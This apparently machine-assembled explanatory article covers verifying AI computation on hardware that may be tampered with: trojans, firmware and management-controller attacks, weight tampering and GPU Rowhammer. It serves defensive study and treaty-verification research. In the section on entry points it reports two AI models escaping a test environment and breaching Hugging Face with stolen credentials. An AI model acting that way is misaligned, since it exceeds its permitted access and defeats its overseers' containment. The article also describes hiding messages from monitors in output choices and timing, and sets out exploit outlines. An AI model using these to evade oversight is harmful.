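# Verifying computation performed on possibly compromised hardware

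## Checking a machine that may have been altered

Verifying computation on possibly compromised hardware means establishing whether a computer did what its operator claims, when someone may have tampered with the computer. This is hard partly because people can inspect a computation only with other machines, which may also have been altered. Nobody can tell by looking whether a chip with many billions of transistors is intact.

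The prover runs the machines and makes a claim about a result ("this program, given this input, produced this output") or about how the machines were used ("these chips answered customers' queries last month and trained nothing"). The verifier checks the claim, but did not build the machines, often cannot open them, and receives only numbers that either an altered or an unaltered machine could have produced. Ordinary safeguards such as test programs, virus scanners and activity logs are of limited help because they all run on the node (one machine in a computing cluster, with its processors, memory, network card and firmware), and whoever controls the node at a low enough level also controls what they report.

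### Where tampering can enter

Tampering can begin with the design of a chip. Engineers describe the circuits in a specialised programming language, buy ready-made blocks from other firms, and use commercial software to turn the description into a layout of transistors. Someone with access to any of these can add a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the circuit that stays hidden from the user, and every chip of that design will carry it. The trojan may do nothing until a rare input or condition, called a trigger, activates it. Testing is a weak defence against such trojans. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, trying every possible value at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

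Even if a chip's design is clean, an attacker with access to the factory's production files can alter the chip made from it. One company, TSMC, makes approximately 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The board considers this concentration an advantage for oversight, since few firms would have to cooperate. It also means that a compromise at a single manufacturer could affect almost everyone who uses these chips. Checking whether a finished chip matches its design is an unsolved problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing a scanned chip layout with the written description of its circuits as an open research challenge.

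The finished chip then goes onto a circuit board with memory, a network card, power regulators and usually a management controller (BMC), a small computer that can control the server even when it is switched off. An attacker at the assembly plant, or at any of its suppliers, could add a component or swap one for a counterfeit. During shipping, a crate spends days in warehouses and at customs, where people who never worked for a manufacturer have access to it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board therefore wants stronger supply chains, so that nobody can smuggle chips or manipulate them before they reach a secure enclosure.

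An attacker can alter firmware, the stored software that runs below a device's operating system, without physical contact. Manufacturers update firmware throughout a device's life, so an attacker who gains control of the update process or an administrator's account can change how a node behaves years after an inspector found its circuits clean. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove the change.

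Once a cluster is running, the remaining entry points are open to those who already have some access to it: an employee with a badge, another tenant whose programs share the same machine, or an AI agent that the operator itself started. The last became a practical worry in July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, partly by using stolen credentials. That breach involved software and passwords rather than altered chips. Still, an agent that can obtain an administrator's credentials may also gain the access needed to change firmware, and the operator could then make a false claim about its own cluster while believing it to be true.

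### What an altered node can do

A compromised node can misbehave in four ways, and they call for different checks.

An altered machine can return a wrong result. It might record a pass for a safety test that a model failed, or change the model's weights during a training step by slightly different amounts than the declared program would have. Faulty hardware can also return a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption, so a wrong result by itself does not prove that anyone cheated.

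An altered machine can leak data, such as the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or a customer's documents. A crude leak sends an extra message to an outside address, which a network monitor can spot. A subtler leak uses a side channel, an unintended path for information such as timing, power draw or radio emission.

A compromised machine can run computation that nobody declared to the verifier. It can also misreport its own identity and state, for instance by presenting outdated firmware as current or an altered chip as genuine.

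A verifier who guards against one of these may learn nothing about the others. For example, a cluster might run 1,000 declared jobs correctly during the day and train an undeclared model at night. The verifier could repeat all 1,000 jobs on a perfect machine and find no errors. A power meter would show the night-time load, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that such add-on instruments cannot establish what computation the chips performed. A meter would therefore miss a forbidden job that draws as much power as the permitted job it replaced.

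Even a correct answer can leak information through the timing of its release. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Later checks on the recorded data cannot catch signals hidden in timing, in the analogue shape of the pulses on the wire, or in the header fields of network traffic, so they also add a separate gateway device to erase those channels as the traffic passes.

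Even the content of an approved answer can carry a hidden message. AI chips do low-precision arithmetic in parallel, and small differences in the order of operations can change the last digits of a result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes how a cheating prover can blame deliberate differences on this apparent noise. If the verifier must accept several slightly different outputs as correct, the prover can encode a message in its choice among them, and complete monitoring of the traffic will not reveal it.

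An identity check does not establish what a chip is computing or whether its results are correct. A genuine chip with approved firmware will run a prohibited training job just as it would a permitted one, unless the firmware restricts or records the work. A counterfeit chip may still compute correctly.

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules along similar lines. For declared use, a verifier must confirm that models and outputs were produced as claimed and that they have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test. For undeclared use, the verifier must account for all the capacity of known data centres and rule out hidden ones. Inspecting a known machine cannot show whether there is another elsewhere, so three of the six layers of verification in their scheme rely on people rather than devices, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence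 work.

### Who doubts whom

How much of this matters depends on who is checking the machine. A laboratory that doubts its supplier has the easiest job, because it owns the machines, chooses what runs on them, and can take a sample apart or compare two suppliers' products. It is concerned about a corrupted training run or the theft of its models. It is less concerned about undeclared work, because it declares the work itself, though a trojan or an intruder could still divert some capacity.

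A cloud customer has no physical access to the provider's hardware and sees little beyond the outputs and the bill. The provider might run a smaller model than the one the customer pays for, or skip part of a fine-tuning job (further training of an existing model on the customer's data). *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes one remedy, a system called AFTUNE. The provider divides the computation into blocks and records fingerprints of the data at the boundaries between them. The customer then reruns blocks of its choice and compares the results with the record, allowing for legitimate rounding differences. Each block depends only on its boundary data, so the customer can check one without redoing everything before it, or check many at once. The customer reruns the blocks inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that its maker has sealed off from the other software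 on the machine. The customer therefore still relies on a processor, but only for the check.

A state that checks another state's data centre can take little for granted. The prover physically holds the machines, may have the support of a chip industry and an intelligence service, and can prepare for years. It also has legitimate secrets, so it will refuse any inspection that exposes its models or military uses. The verifier may distrust chips made by the prover's industry, and the prover may suspect that the verifier's monitoring device is a tool for espionage. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states have no reliable way to learn in detail what another state computes, and that satellites and spying help little. The prover therefore has to cooperate and demonstrate its compliance. Under many agreements, each state would be both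 prover and verifier.

The claims in such an agreement could be quite specific. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives three examples: certain chips only run finished models and do not train any, the deployed model passed agreed tests, and a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification systems and has a pilot under way on a rack of NVIDIA accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI training and use).

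The usual model of the opponent is a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. This makes verification somewhat easier, because a check only has to make discovery likely enough to deter cheating. Baker and colleagues observe that an agreement could also presume a violation when a party fails to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

The dispute between states draws attention now partly because more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. Nolan reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that he gave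 no details and that mutual distrust is high.

Experts disagree widely on whether such an agreement could rely on hardware. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for building verification into the hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

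### Hashes, commitments, signatures and the trusted computing base

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint called a hash, and any change to the input changes the hash unpredictably. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The full hash is 256 bits long, and finding two inputs with the same hash by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A verifier can therefore check whether two very large files match by comparing their hashes.

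A commitment uses a hash to show whether data has changed since a given time. Suppose the prover gives the verifier the hash of its training log on Monday. On Friday the verifier asks for the log, hashes it and compares the two hashes. If the prover changed an entry on Wednesday, they will differ. When the data is easy to guess, such as a single yes or no, the verifier could hash both possibilities and learn the answer before Friday. To prevent this, the prover appends a long random string to the data before hashing it and reveals the string only on Friday. A commitment cannot detect entries that were already false on Monday.

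A digital signature ties a statement to the holder of a secret key. In a toy version of the RSA method, a chip holds the secret number 7, and the numbers 3 and 33 are public. To sign the statement "firmware version 2", the chip computes 2⁷ = 128, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 29. The verifier computes 29³ = 24,389, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 2, which matches the version number. If someone changes the statement to "version 3", the signature still yields 2 and the check fails. Real keys have hundreds of digits, because anyone who can factor the public number (here 33 = 3 × 11) can work out the secret one. The signature proves that someone used the key, but not that the firmware is version 2 or that the key never left the chip.

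The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a check to be reliable. If a customer checks a cloud computation by repeating it on a laptop, the base consists of the laptop's hardware, its operating system and the program that compares the two answers, but not the cloud's chips. If the customer instead relies on a signed statement from the cloud's chip, the base includes that chip's design, its factory, its firmware and the custody of its key.

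Rival states must also both accept the base, so Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid using any processor that both must trust. They copy the traffic with passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre and run no software. Where the system needs random numbers, they use coin-flip protocols. In the textbook form, the prover commits to a secret bit, the verifier announces a bit, and the prover then reveals its own. The outcome is 0 if the bits agree and 1 if they differ. It is random as long as at least one of the two chose at random, so neither has to trust the other's equipment.

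Researchers hold three broad views on what the base should contain. The first is that chips should provide attestation, a signed statement of what the chip is and what software it is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as still needing research before AI accelerators can support it for governance. The second is that each output should carry a mathematical proof of its correctness. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that checking such a proof typically takes much less computation than repeating the work. The verifier then doesn't have to trust the prover's hardware, but the prover needs a lot of extra computation to produce the proof. The third is that the verifier should recompute random samples of the work on other machines. This is close to the replay methods that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) classes as low-overhead but able to give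 only statistical guarantees.

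## Altered chips and implants found in real equipment

Researchers have built many hardware trojans in laboratories, but the public record of hardware tampering in real equipment is short, leaving aside firmware attacks and counterfeit parts. In a few cases, a government certainly planted something. In others, researchers found a hidden function in a chip on sale but could not establish why it was there. The rest are accusations without physical evidence.

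### Deliberate tampering

In 1984 the US National Security Agency (NSA) discovered that Soviet intelligence had bugged electric typewriters used by American diplomats. The bugs were in sixteen IBM Selectrics, thirteen at the embassy in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad, according to *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), the NSA's history of the operation it code-named GUNMAN.

A Selectric typewriter prints with a ball covered in raised characters. Each key moves a different combination of metal arms, which turn and tilt the ball. Soviet engineers replaced six of the arms with non-magnetic ones that each had a strong magnet at the tip, and hid sensors and circuits inside a metal support bar. The sensors detected the magnets' movement. The circuits reduced each keystroke to a four-bit code, stored up to eight codes and then sent them by radio in a short burst. Four bits can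 distinguish only 16 patterns, far fewer than the characters on the ball, so the eavesdroppers probably reconstructed the text using the statistics of the language. They received nothing for spaces or hyphens, which do not move the ball.

A skilled technician could install the bug in about half an hour. Maneki thinks Soviet agents most likely did this while Soviet customs held the typewriters. American inspectors came close to finding the bugs in 1978, when they discovered an unexplained antenna in the embassy's chimney. A technician also x-rayed some typewriters, but only the motor, the switch and the start capacitor, because he assumed a bug would alter the power supply. The early bugs ran on batteries. Their radio bursts were too short for the inspectors' older equipment to register and used the same frequency band as Soviet television. The eavesdroppers could also switch the bugs off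 remotely during an inspection.

The successful search began after a warning from an ally, which had found a Soviet implant in different equipment at its own embassy. The NSA replaced the Moscow embassy's electronic equipment and shipped the old machines, about 11 tons in all, to Maryland. There, some 25 people x-rayed each item and compared the images with those of unaltered machines. One technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch, x-rayed the rest of the machine and found the circuits in the bar. He later attributed the discovery to luck. His colleagues saw the x-rays the next morning but still argued about whether the circuits were a bug, because some Selectrics had memory circuits of their own.

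Many of the investigators had expected to find the bug in a cipher machine. The typewriters handled the same secrets before encryption, so they were part of the embassy's trusted computing base, but nobody had guarded them accordingly.

The altered typewriters could be detected because they differed from clean ones. That comparison doesn't help when the manufacturer is the attacker, as was the case with Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in June 1970, each taking half the shares, and the CIA became sole owner in June 1994, according to Crypto Museum, whose staff advised the journalists who exposed the operation. From 1970 onwards, the two services rigged the machines to let them read customers' messages, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on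 world leaders?* The customers included Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican, according to *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller 2020, reprinted in the Daily Herald).

The owners controlled the company's algorithms, so they could build a weakness into the design. A customer comparing two machines of the same model would have found no difference, and both would have encrypted and decrypted every message correctly. Repeating a computation on a second machine from the same supplier therefore cannot detect this kind of tampering.

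The NSA has also altered equipment made by companies it did not own. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal newsletter article by an NSA manager, describes how staff intercept servers and routers on their way to a target, take them to a secret location, install "beacon implants", repack them and send them on. (SIGINT is signals intelligence, the interception of communications.) The manager calls these operations some of the most productive that the agency's hacking unit carries out.

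The article's main example is a shipment of devices that the NSA altered on their way to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, which used them in the country's internet backbone. After several months, a beacon contacted the NSA, and its analysts discovered that Syria's mobile phone network ran over the same backbone. They began copying records of who called whom and from where, and used this access to reach other mobile networks in the region. The article describes the beacon only as an implant, so it may have been an added component or altered software.

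The newsletter became public in 2014 with photographs of NSA employees opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company began shipping some equipment to fake addresses (Schneier, 2015, *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*). Cisco's reviewers concluded that the document contained no information about specific Cisco products (Cisco, *Customer Recommendations*). A fake address helps because an interceptor has to know which box is going to the target, but it would not help against someone who altered every box at the factory.

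### Hidden functions of unknown purpose

The ProASIC3 is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. The configuration contains the buyer's design, which competitors may want to copy. In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) showed that the chip has a function for reading the configuration back out. Actel, the chip's developer and later part of Microsemi, had advertised that nobody could do this because the chip had no such function.

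They examined the chip's test port, which follows the common JTAG standard and lets engineers send commands directly to the circuits. They learned the commands for normal operations from files generated by Actel's design software. They then tried the remaining command values and found many that had an effect, including one that required a 128-bit key.

Skorobogatov and Woods found the key through a side channel, the chip's power draw. Power draw varies slightly with the data a chip is handling, so someone who measures it precisely can tell whether part of a guessed key is correct. The chip's designers had suppressed this signal well. Skorobogatov and Woods estimated that standard laboratory equipment would detect a difference only when 32 consecutive bits of the guess were right. At an estimated 15 seconds or so per measurement, trying all 2³² combinations would take about 2,000 years. With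 a more sensitive sensor that Woods's company had patented, they extracted the key in about a day.

The key unlocked the function that Actel said did not exist. It also let the researchers reprogram protected memory, including the user's security keys. With the help of other hidden commands, they recovered a design from an erased chip. They found the same function in every other Actel and Microsemi product they analysed. No software update can remove it, because it is part of the silicon. An attacker would ordinarily need physical access to the test port. The researchers warned that a remote attack might be possible on systems that update their chips over a network, but they did not demonstrate one.

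Microsemi replied that the chip had "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security", according to Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012). The company described the function as an internal facility for factory tests and failure analysis, disabled in all chips it shipped. In the same statement, it said that once a customer has programmed the chip, only the customer's passcode can open the facility, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*. Skorobogatov and Woods answered that this protection works only if the customer also programs a special fuse, and that the company did not tell customers about the fuse.

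Much of the argument was over the word "backdoor". Skorobogatov and Woods use it for any undocumented way, whatever its purpose, to reach data that the user is supposed to be able to protect. They called this one deliberate because they found traces of it in Actel's design software. The traces make an accident unlikely, but a factory test function would also leave them.

In *Bogus story*, the security researcher Robert Graham (2012) considers an innocent explanation much more likely. Chip designers routinely buy ready-made test circuits and leave them in the finished product, since each change to a chip is expensive. A manufacturer may then protect the dangerous commands with a secret key, which some people would call a safeguard and others a backdoor. Press reports had blamed Chinese factories, but Graham thinks this highly improbable because adding such a complex function during manufacture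 would be extremely difficult. However, a factory might re-enable a disabled function by changing a single bit.

In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denies having accused China and reports that Microsemi later reviewed the findings with the researchers and confirmed that this was the factory test interface. That supports the innocent explanation, although Microsemi had the most to lose if that explanation was wrong. The explanation also does not excuse Actel's advertising. A reader complained that Actel had explicitly sold the chip as having no way to read the configuration back, and Graham himself accepted this as a strong argument.

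Twelve years later, the security company Quarkslab (2024) reported a similar function, a hardware backdoor, in a chip for the contactless cards that many hotels use as room keys. These cards follow the MIFARE Classic design of the Dutch chipmaker NXP, in which the card's owner sets secret keys for each section of the memory. Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released the compatible chip, the FM11RF08S, in 2020. It resisted every known attack that required only the card, and Quarkslab found the backdoor while breaking this protection.

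Teuwen (2024), in *MIFARE Classic*, tested the FM11RF08S card by sending it commands outside its specification, a method called fuzzing. The card accepted some of them but required a key that the owner had not set. Teuwen reports that a single key worked on every FM11RF08S he tested. With it he could read all the stored data, even where the settings forbade this, but could not change any. The key also gave him a faster way to recover the owner's keys. He recovered 32 random keys from one card in about 17 minutes, and the least favourable arrangement took 33 minutes. An attacker with a few minutes near a card could therefore often clone it, and a supplier who had handled the card before delivery could recover its keys almost instantly.

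Teuwen leaves the question of intent open. Fudan's previous chip, on sale since at least 2007, has the same function with a different key. That older key also works on an old Infineon card and on cards that NXP made between 1998 and 2001. A shared or copied design is a simpler explanation than three companies choosing the same key independently, but nobody has documented one. The new key in the 2020 chip suggests that someone at Fudan knew about the function and kept it, perhaps for testing.

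### Allegations without a specimen

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards from Supermicro, a Californian company, and gained a way into its customers' networks. According to a summary by SiliconANGLE (2018), Amazon had hired outside specialists to examine servers used by Elemental Technologies, a video company it bought in 2015, and they supposedly found a chip "not much bigger than a grain of rice" that was not in the board's design.

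Apple and Amazon disputed Bloomberg's story. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. Their statements are weaker than a finding that the boards were clean. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), the security expert Bruce Schneier considered the attack plausible but did not believe it had happened. He reasoned that if someone had put malicious chips on large numbers of boards, a photograph of one would have appeared by then. He added that there are easier and less obvious ways to plant a backdoor.

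The same reporters returned to the subject in February 2021. Robertson and Riley (2021), in *The Long Hack*, describe three incidents:

- In 2010 the US Department of Defense found thousands of servers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in the chips that start up the machine.
- In 2014 Intel discovered that Chinese hackers had entered its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
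- In 2015 the FBI warned several companies about an extra chip, loaded with backdoor code, in one manufacturer's machines.

Only the 2015 incident involves an added chip. The other two are attacks on firmware and updates.

Data Center Dynamics notes that the report quotes several technology employees who say the FBI briefed them, while government agencies declined to comment. Supermicro (2021) called the article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and quoted the NSA as unable to confirm the incident. *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions* (Hackett, 2021) describes the original report as "contentious and widely disputed". The employees' accounts of FBI briefings are evidence that the FBI was worried, but not that the chip existed. An altered board examined by an independent laboratory would be much stronger evidence than any number of such accounts.

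On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI accelerator designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and statements by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. It released no test results. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a remote means of access or control. In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, also said the chips had no kill switches or spyware, and argued that building in such features would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit.

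Chinese customers could not easily check that denial, and the ProASIC3 case shows that a manufacturer can be wrong about what its own chip can do. The dispute also matters for verification between states, because a function that lets the US government confirm a chip's location may look like a backdoor to the country that bought it.

### Rare, or rarely found?

This record may mean that deliberate trojans in commercial chips are rare, or that people rarely look for them and seldom disclose the ones they find.

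The argument that malicious chip changes are rare rests mainly on cost. Graham estimates that changing a chip design costs millions of dollars, although he later conceded that altering a single layer costs less. An attacker who can steal a password or corrupt a firmware update gains similar access for far less money. The cases are also consistent with rarity, since none is a proven malicious change to the circuits of a commercial chip. The Soviet bugs were parts added to finished typewriters, Crypto AG belonged to the intelligence services that rigged it, and the two hidden chip functions may have been meant for testing.

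But the hidden functions and implants that did come to light had often been there for a long time:

| Case | Period before discovery or disclosure | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Bugged typewriters | 1976 to 1984 | An ally's warning, then x-rays |
| Crypto AG | 1970 to 2020 | Journalists' investigation |
| Intercepted shipments | 2010 or earlier to 2014 | Leaked NSA document |
| ProASIC3 | 2005 to 2012 | Researchers testing one chip |
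| Fudan cards | 2007 or earlier to 2024 | Researcher trying unusual commands |

No buyer's routine inspection uncovered any of them. The Fudan case is the most telling, because researchers had been publishing attacks on MIFARE Classic cards since 2007 and still missed a function that light fuzzing revealed. Both hidden chip functions were fairly easy to find because they responded to simple commands, and a trojan with a rare trigger would not have responded to them. Skorobogatov and Woods add that taking a chip apart completely is extremely expensive and will not help if only a small fraction of the chips contain the trojan.

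People who find tampering may also have good reasons to keep it secret. After the typewriter discovery, the NSA briefed its senior staff one at a time in a soundproof chamber. The public learned of the bugs from a leak to CBS in March 1985, which infuriated the director of the CIA. Maneki's history, published 27 years later, does not name the ally that gave the warning. A company that found an altered board in its servers would have to consider how disclosure might affect its customers and share price.

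The known cases are too few and too haphazardly recorded to show how often commercial chips are tampered with. They are much better evidence that states tamper with equipment when they have custody of it and a particular target in mind. This matters more than the commercial rate to a verifier checking a rival state's data centre, because the prover has custody of the machines.

A random survey of chips could separate the two readings. Suppose inspectors took apart 300 randomly chosen chip designs and found no trojans. If 1% of designs contained one, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate above 1% would be unlikely. This assumes the inspectors never miss a trojan. If they caught only one in ten, the same result would make only rates above about 10% unlikely. To measure how many they miss, the organisers would have to secretly add chips with known trojans to the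 sample. The inspectors would also have to commit in advance to publishing every result, so that a government or manufacturer could not suppress unwelcome findings.

Even a well-run random survey would probably miss tampering aimed at a few people. If the NSA had tested Selectrics bought at random from shops around the world, it would almost certainly have found nothing. But six of the 44 typewriters in the first batch from the Moscow embassy, which came from its most sensitive offices, contained a bug.

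## Compromised firmware, memory faults and counterfeit parts

An attacker can take control of a server by changing the firmware that runs on its chips, without altering the chips themselves. There is better evidence for such attacks than for hardware trojans. Investigators have recovered malicious firmware from working servers, and the US government has confirmed that attackers exploited a flaw in widely used management controllers.

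### Control from below the operating system

A management controller has its own processor, memory and network connection, so that administrators can manage thousands of servers remotely. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, an administrator can use the controller to see the server's screen, type on its keyboard, change its start-up settings, install firmware and choose what software the server boots. The controller also collects temperature and power readings, so a verifier who uses a server's own power readings to look for undeclared work is relying on the controller.

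Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the server's disk does not remove an attacker's changes to the controller's firmware, which is stored on a separate memory chip. The attacker can therefore tamper with the new operating system as soon as it starts. Reinstalling the controller's firmware may not remove the changes either, because the program that carries out the update often runs on the controller itself.

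The iLOBleed rootkit, a piece of malware that hides its own presence, exploited this. The Iranian security company Amnpardaz described it in December 2021, after finding it in the management controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. Attackers had used it since at least 2020 to erase the servers' disks repeatedly. They could have installed it over the management network or from an administrator's account on the server. When someone tried to update an infected controller, the rootkit blocked the update but displayed the usual progress messages and then the new version number. A verifier who asked the controller for its firmware version would therefore have received a wrong answer. Investigators could tell the number was false because the login page still had the old version's design.

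The other confirmed case involves MegaRAC, controller firmware that American Megatrends (AMI) supplies to many server manufacturers. A flaw in it, CVE-2024-54085, lets anyone who can reach the controller over the network skip the login and take full control. The security company Eclypsium found the flaw and disclosed it in March 2025. That June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its list of flaws that attackers have used, the first management-controller flaw to appear there. The listing is good evidence that attacks took place, but the agency did not say who had used the flaw, against whom or how often.

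Researchers have demonstrated many more flaws than attackers are known to have used. NVIDIA's security team reverse-engineered a version of AMI's firmware without access to the source code, found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits. One exploit ran the team's code during a login attempt, before the controller checked the password, so it required only network access. Others required a valid login, but the team also found ways to obtain usernames and passwords.

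The team used the controller to get into the server's operating system without any user's credentials. They also wrote directly to the memory chip that holds the server's start-up settings and disabled Secure Boot, which checks that start-up software carries an approved signature. NVIDIA reports that AMI has patched the flaws, and advises operators to keep controllers on an isolated network.

A controller should reject any firmware that its manufacturer has not signed. In January 2025 Supermicro fixed a flaw in this signature check on its boards. In September the security company Binarly showed that an attacker could bypass the fix, and reported another flaw that also defeated a hardware check of the firmware at start-up. The signature check used a list in the firmware file to decide which parts to verify, and an attacker could alter that list. An attacker with administrator access to the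 controller could therefore install malicious firmware that passed as Supermicro's own. Binarly has since found two more such flaws, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, which allow implants that are hard to remove, according to SpaceDaily's *Binarly Unveils Broken Trust Research*.

Manufacturers fix some processor bugs by updating microcode, the stored code inside a processor that determines how it carries out some of its instructions. AMD processors are designed to accept only microcode that AMD has signed. In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed that the signature check used an unsuitable hash function, which let them create their own microcode that passed the check (CVE-2024-56161). They needed administrator access to the machine itself, not just to a virtual machine running on it. To demonstrate the flaw, they changed the instruction that returns a random number so that it always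 returned 4.

Software that uses this instruction to generate encryption keys could create keys that an attacker can guess, even though the program is unaltered and its hash is correct. Running the program twice on the same processor would not reveal the problem, since both runs use the altered instruction. The change disappears when the machine loses power, so an attacker would have to reload it after each restart. AMD has released a fix, but a verifier has to establish that the prover installed it.

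Most of these attacks require administrator access, which would seriously hinder an outsider but not a prover, who owns the machines and appoints the administrators.

### Changing a model while it runs

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration of how someone could use this kind of access to change an AI model's answers. NVIDIA was its partner in the work, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026).

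Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, reports that researchers attacked an NVIDIA computing platform. The attack requires control of either the management controller or the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, and certain protections must be switched off. From the DPU, an attacker can then read and change code and data in the server's memory.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes an attack in which researchers remotely altered a model's weights. The attack took less than a minute, and users had no sign of it. In one test, it raised the model's estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care.

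After the attack, a server may no longer be using the weights it checked when it loaded the model. Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" in a report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). Suppose a prover commits to the hash of a model that passed a safety test. An inspector could hash the file on disk every day and always get the committed value, while the server produced its answers from altered weights in memory.

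The report also warns that a subtle change could lead a model to write insecure code, according to Geller (2026) in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*. This might attract less attention than a wrong forecast about Taiwan. Geller adds that the easiest target is the host machine's ordinary software, such as its operating system and graphics drivers. An attacker would use the controller or the network card mainly to avoid detection by security software.

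NVIDIA reportedly responded that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block them. This is consistent with the demonstration, which required those protections to be off. NVIDIA and the researchers disagree mainly about how much the attack matters in practice, which depends on how many operators configure their servers properly. NVIDIA's argument is weaker when a verifier is checking someone else's computation, because the prover chooses the configuration and the verifier must also check that the protections are on.

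Eclypsium has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells a platform that checks AI data centres' GPUs, servers and management controllers, which Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure* describes as "blindly trusted to arrive secure". It also joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups in December 2025, according to Eclypsium (2025). Kalaycı reports that two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. Their view supports the claim that the attack works, but not any claim about how many data centres are vulnerable to it.

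### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

An attacker without administrator access may still be able to corrupt a model's weights by exploiting a weakness in the memory chips. These chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Each time the chip opens a row to read it, the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. The chip periodically restores the charge in every row, every 32 milliseconds in the GPU memory discussed here. If a program opens a row often enough between restorations, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, breaks the assumption that a program can change only its own data.

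Researchers had used Rowhammer against the main memory of ordinary computers for about a decade before *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that it works on a GPU. The University of Toronto team tested four banks (sections of memory) on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, and flipped eight bits in total. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) recounts that a single flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The model sorted images into 1,000 categories, so 0.1% is no better than guessing.

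One bit can matter this much because of how computers store fractions. A common 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for the digits. The highest exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, and its contribution far exceeds those of the other weights. Flipping the last digit bit would change the same weight by less than 0.1%.

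Later attacks went beyond damaging a model. GPUBreach used flipped bits to alter the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use, and this let an ordinary user take control of the whole machine. GDDRHammer and GeForge achieved the same, but only with the IOMMU switched off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits how much of the server's main memory a device such as a GPU can reach.

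NVIDIA's main recommended defence was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores an extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. This lets the card repair one flipped bit in those 16 bytes and detect two. Three or more can cause it to "repair" the data wrongly without raising an error. The early attacks flipped so few bits that two almost never fell within the same 16 bytes, and ECC stopped all of these attacks.

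Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, overcame this defence by flipping far more bits. Memory chips try to detect rows that a program opens suspiciously often, and earlier attacks evaded detection by opening decoy rows just as often as the rows that did the damage. GPUThor spends much less of its effort on decoys. The difference on the same model of card is enormous:

| Attack | Flipped bits per memory bank, RTX A6000 | What the attackers achieved |
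|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | Ruined a model's accuracy |
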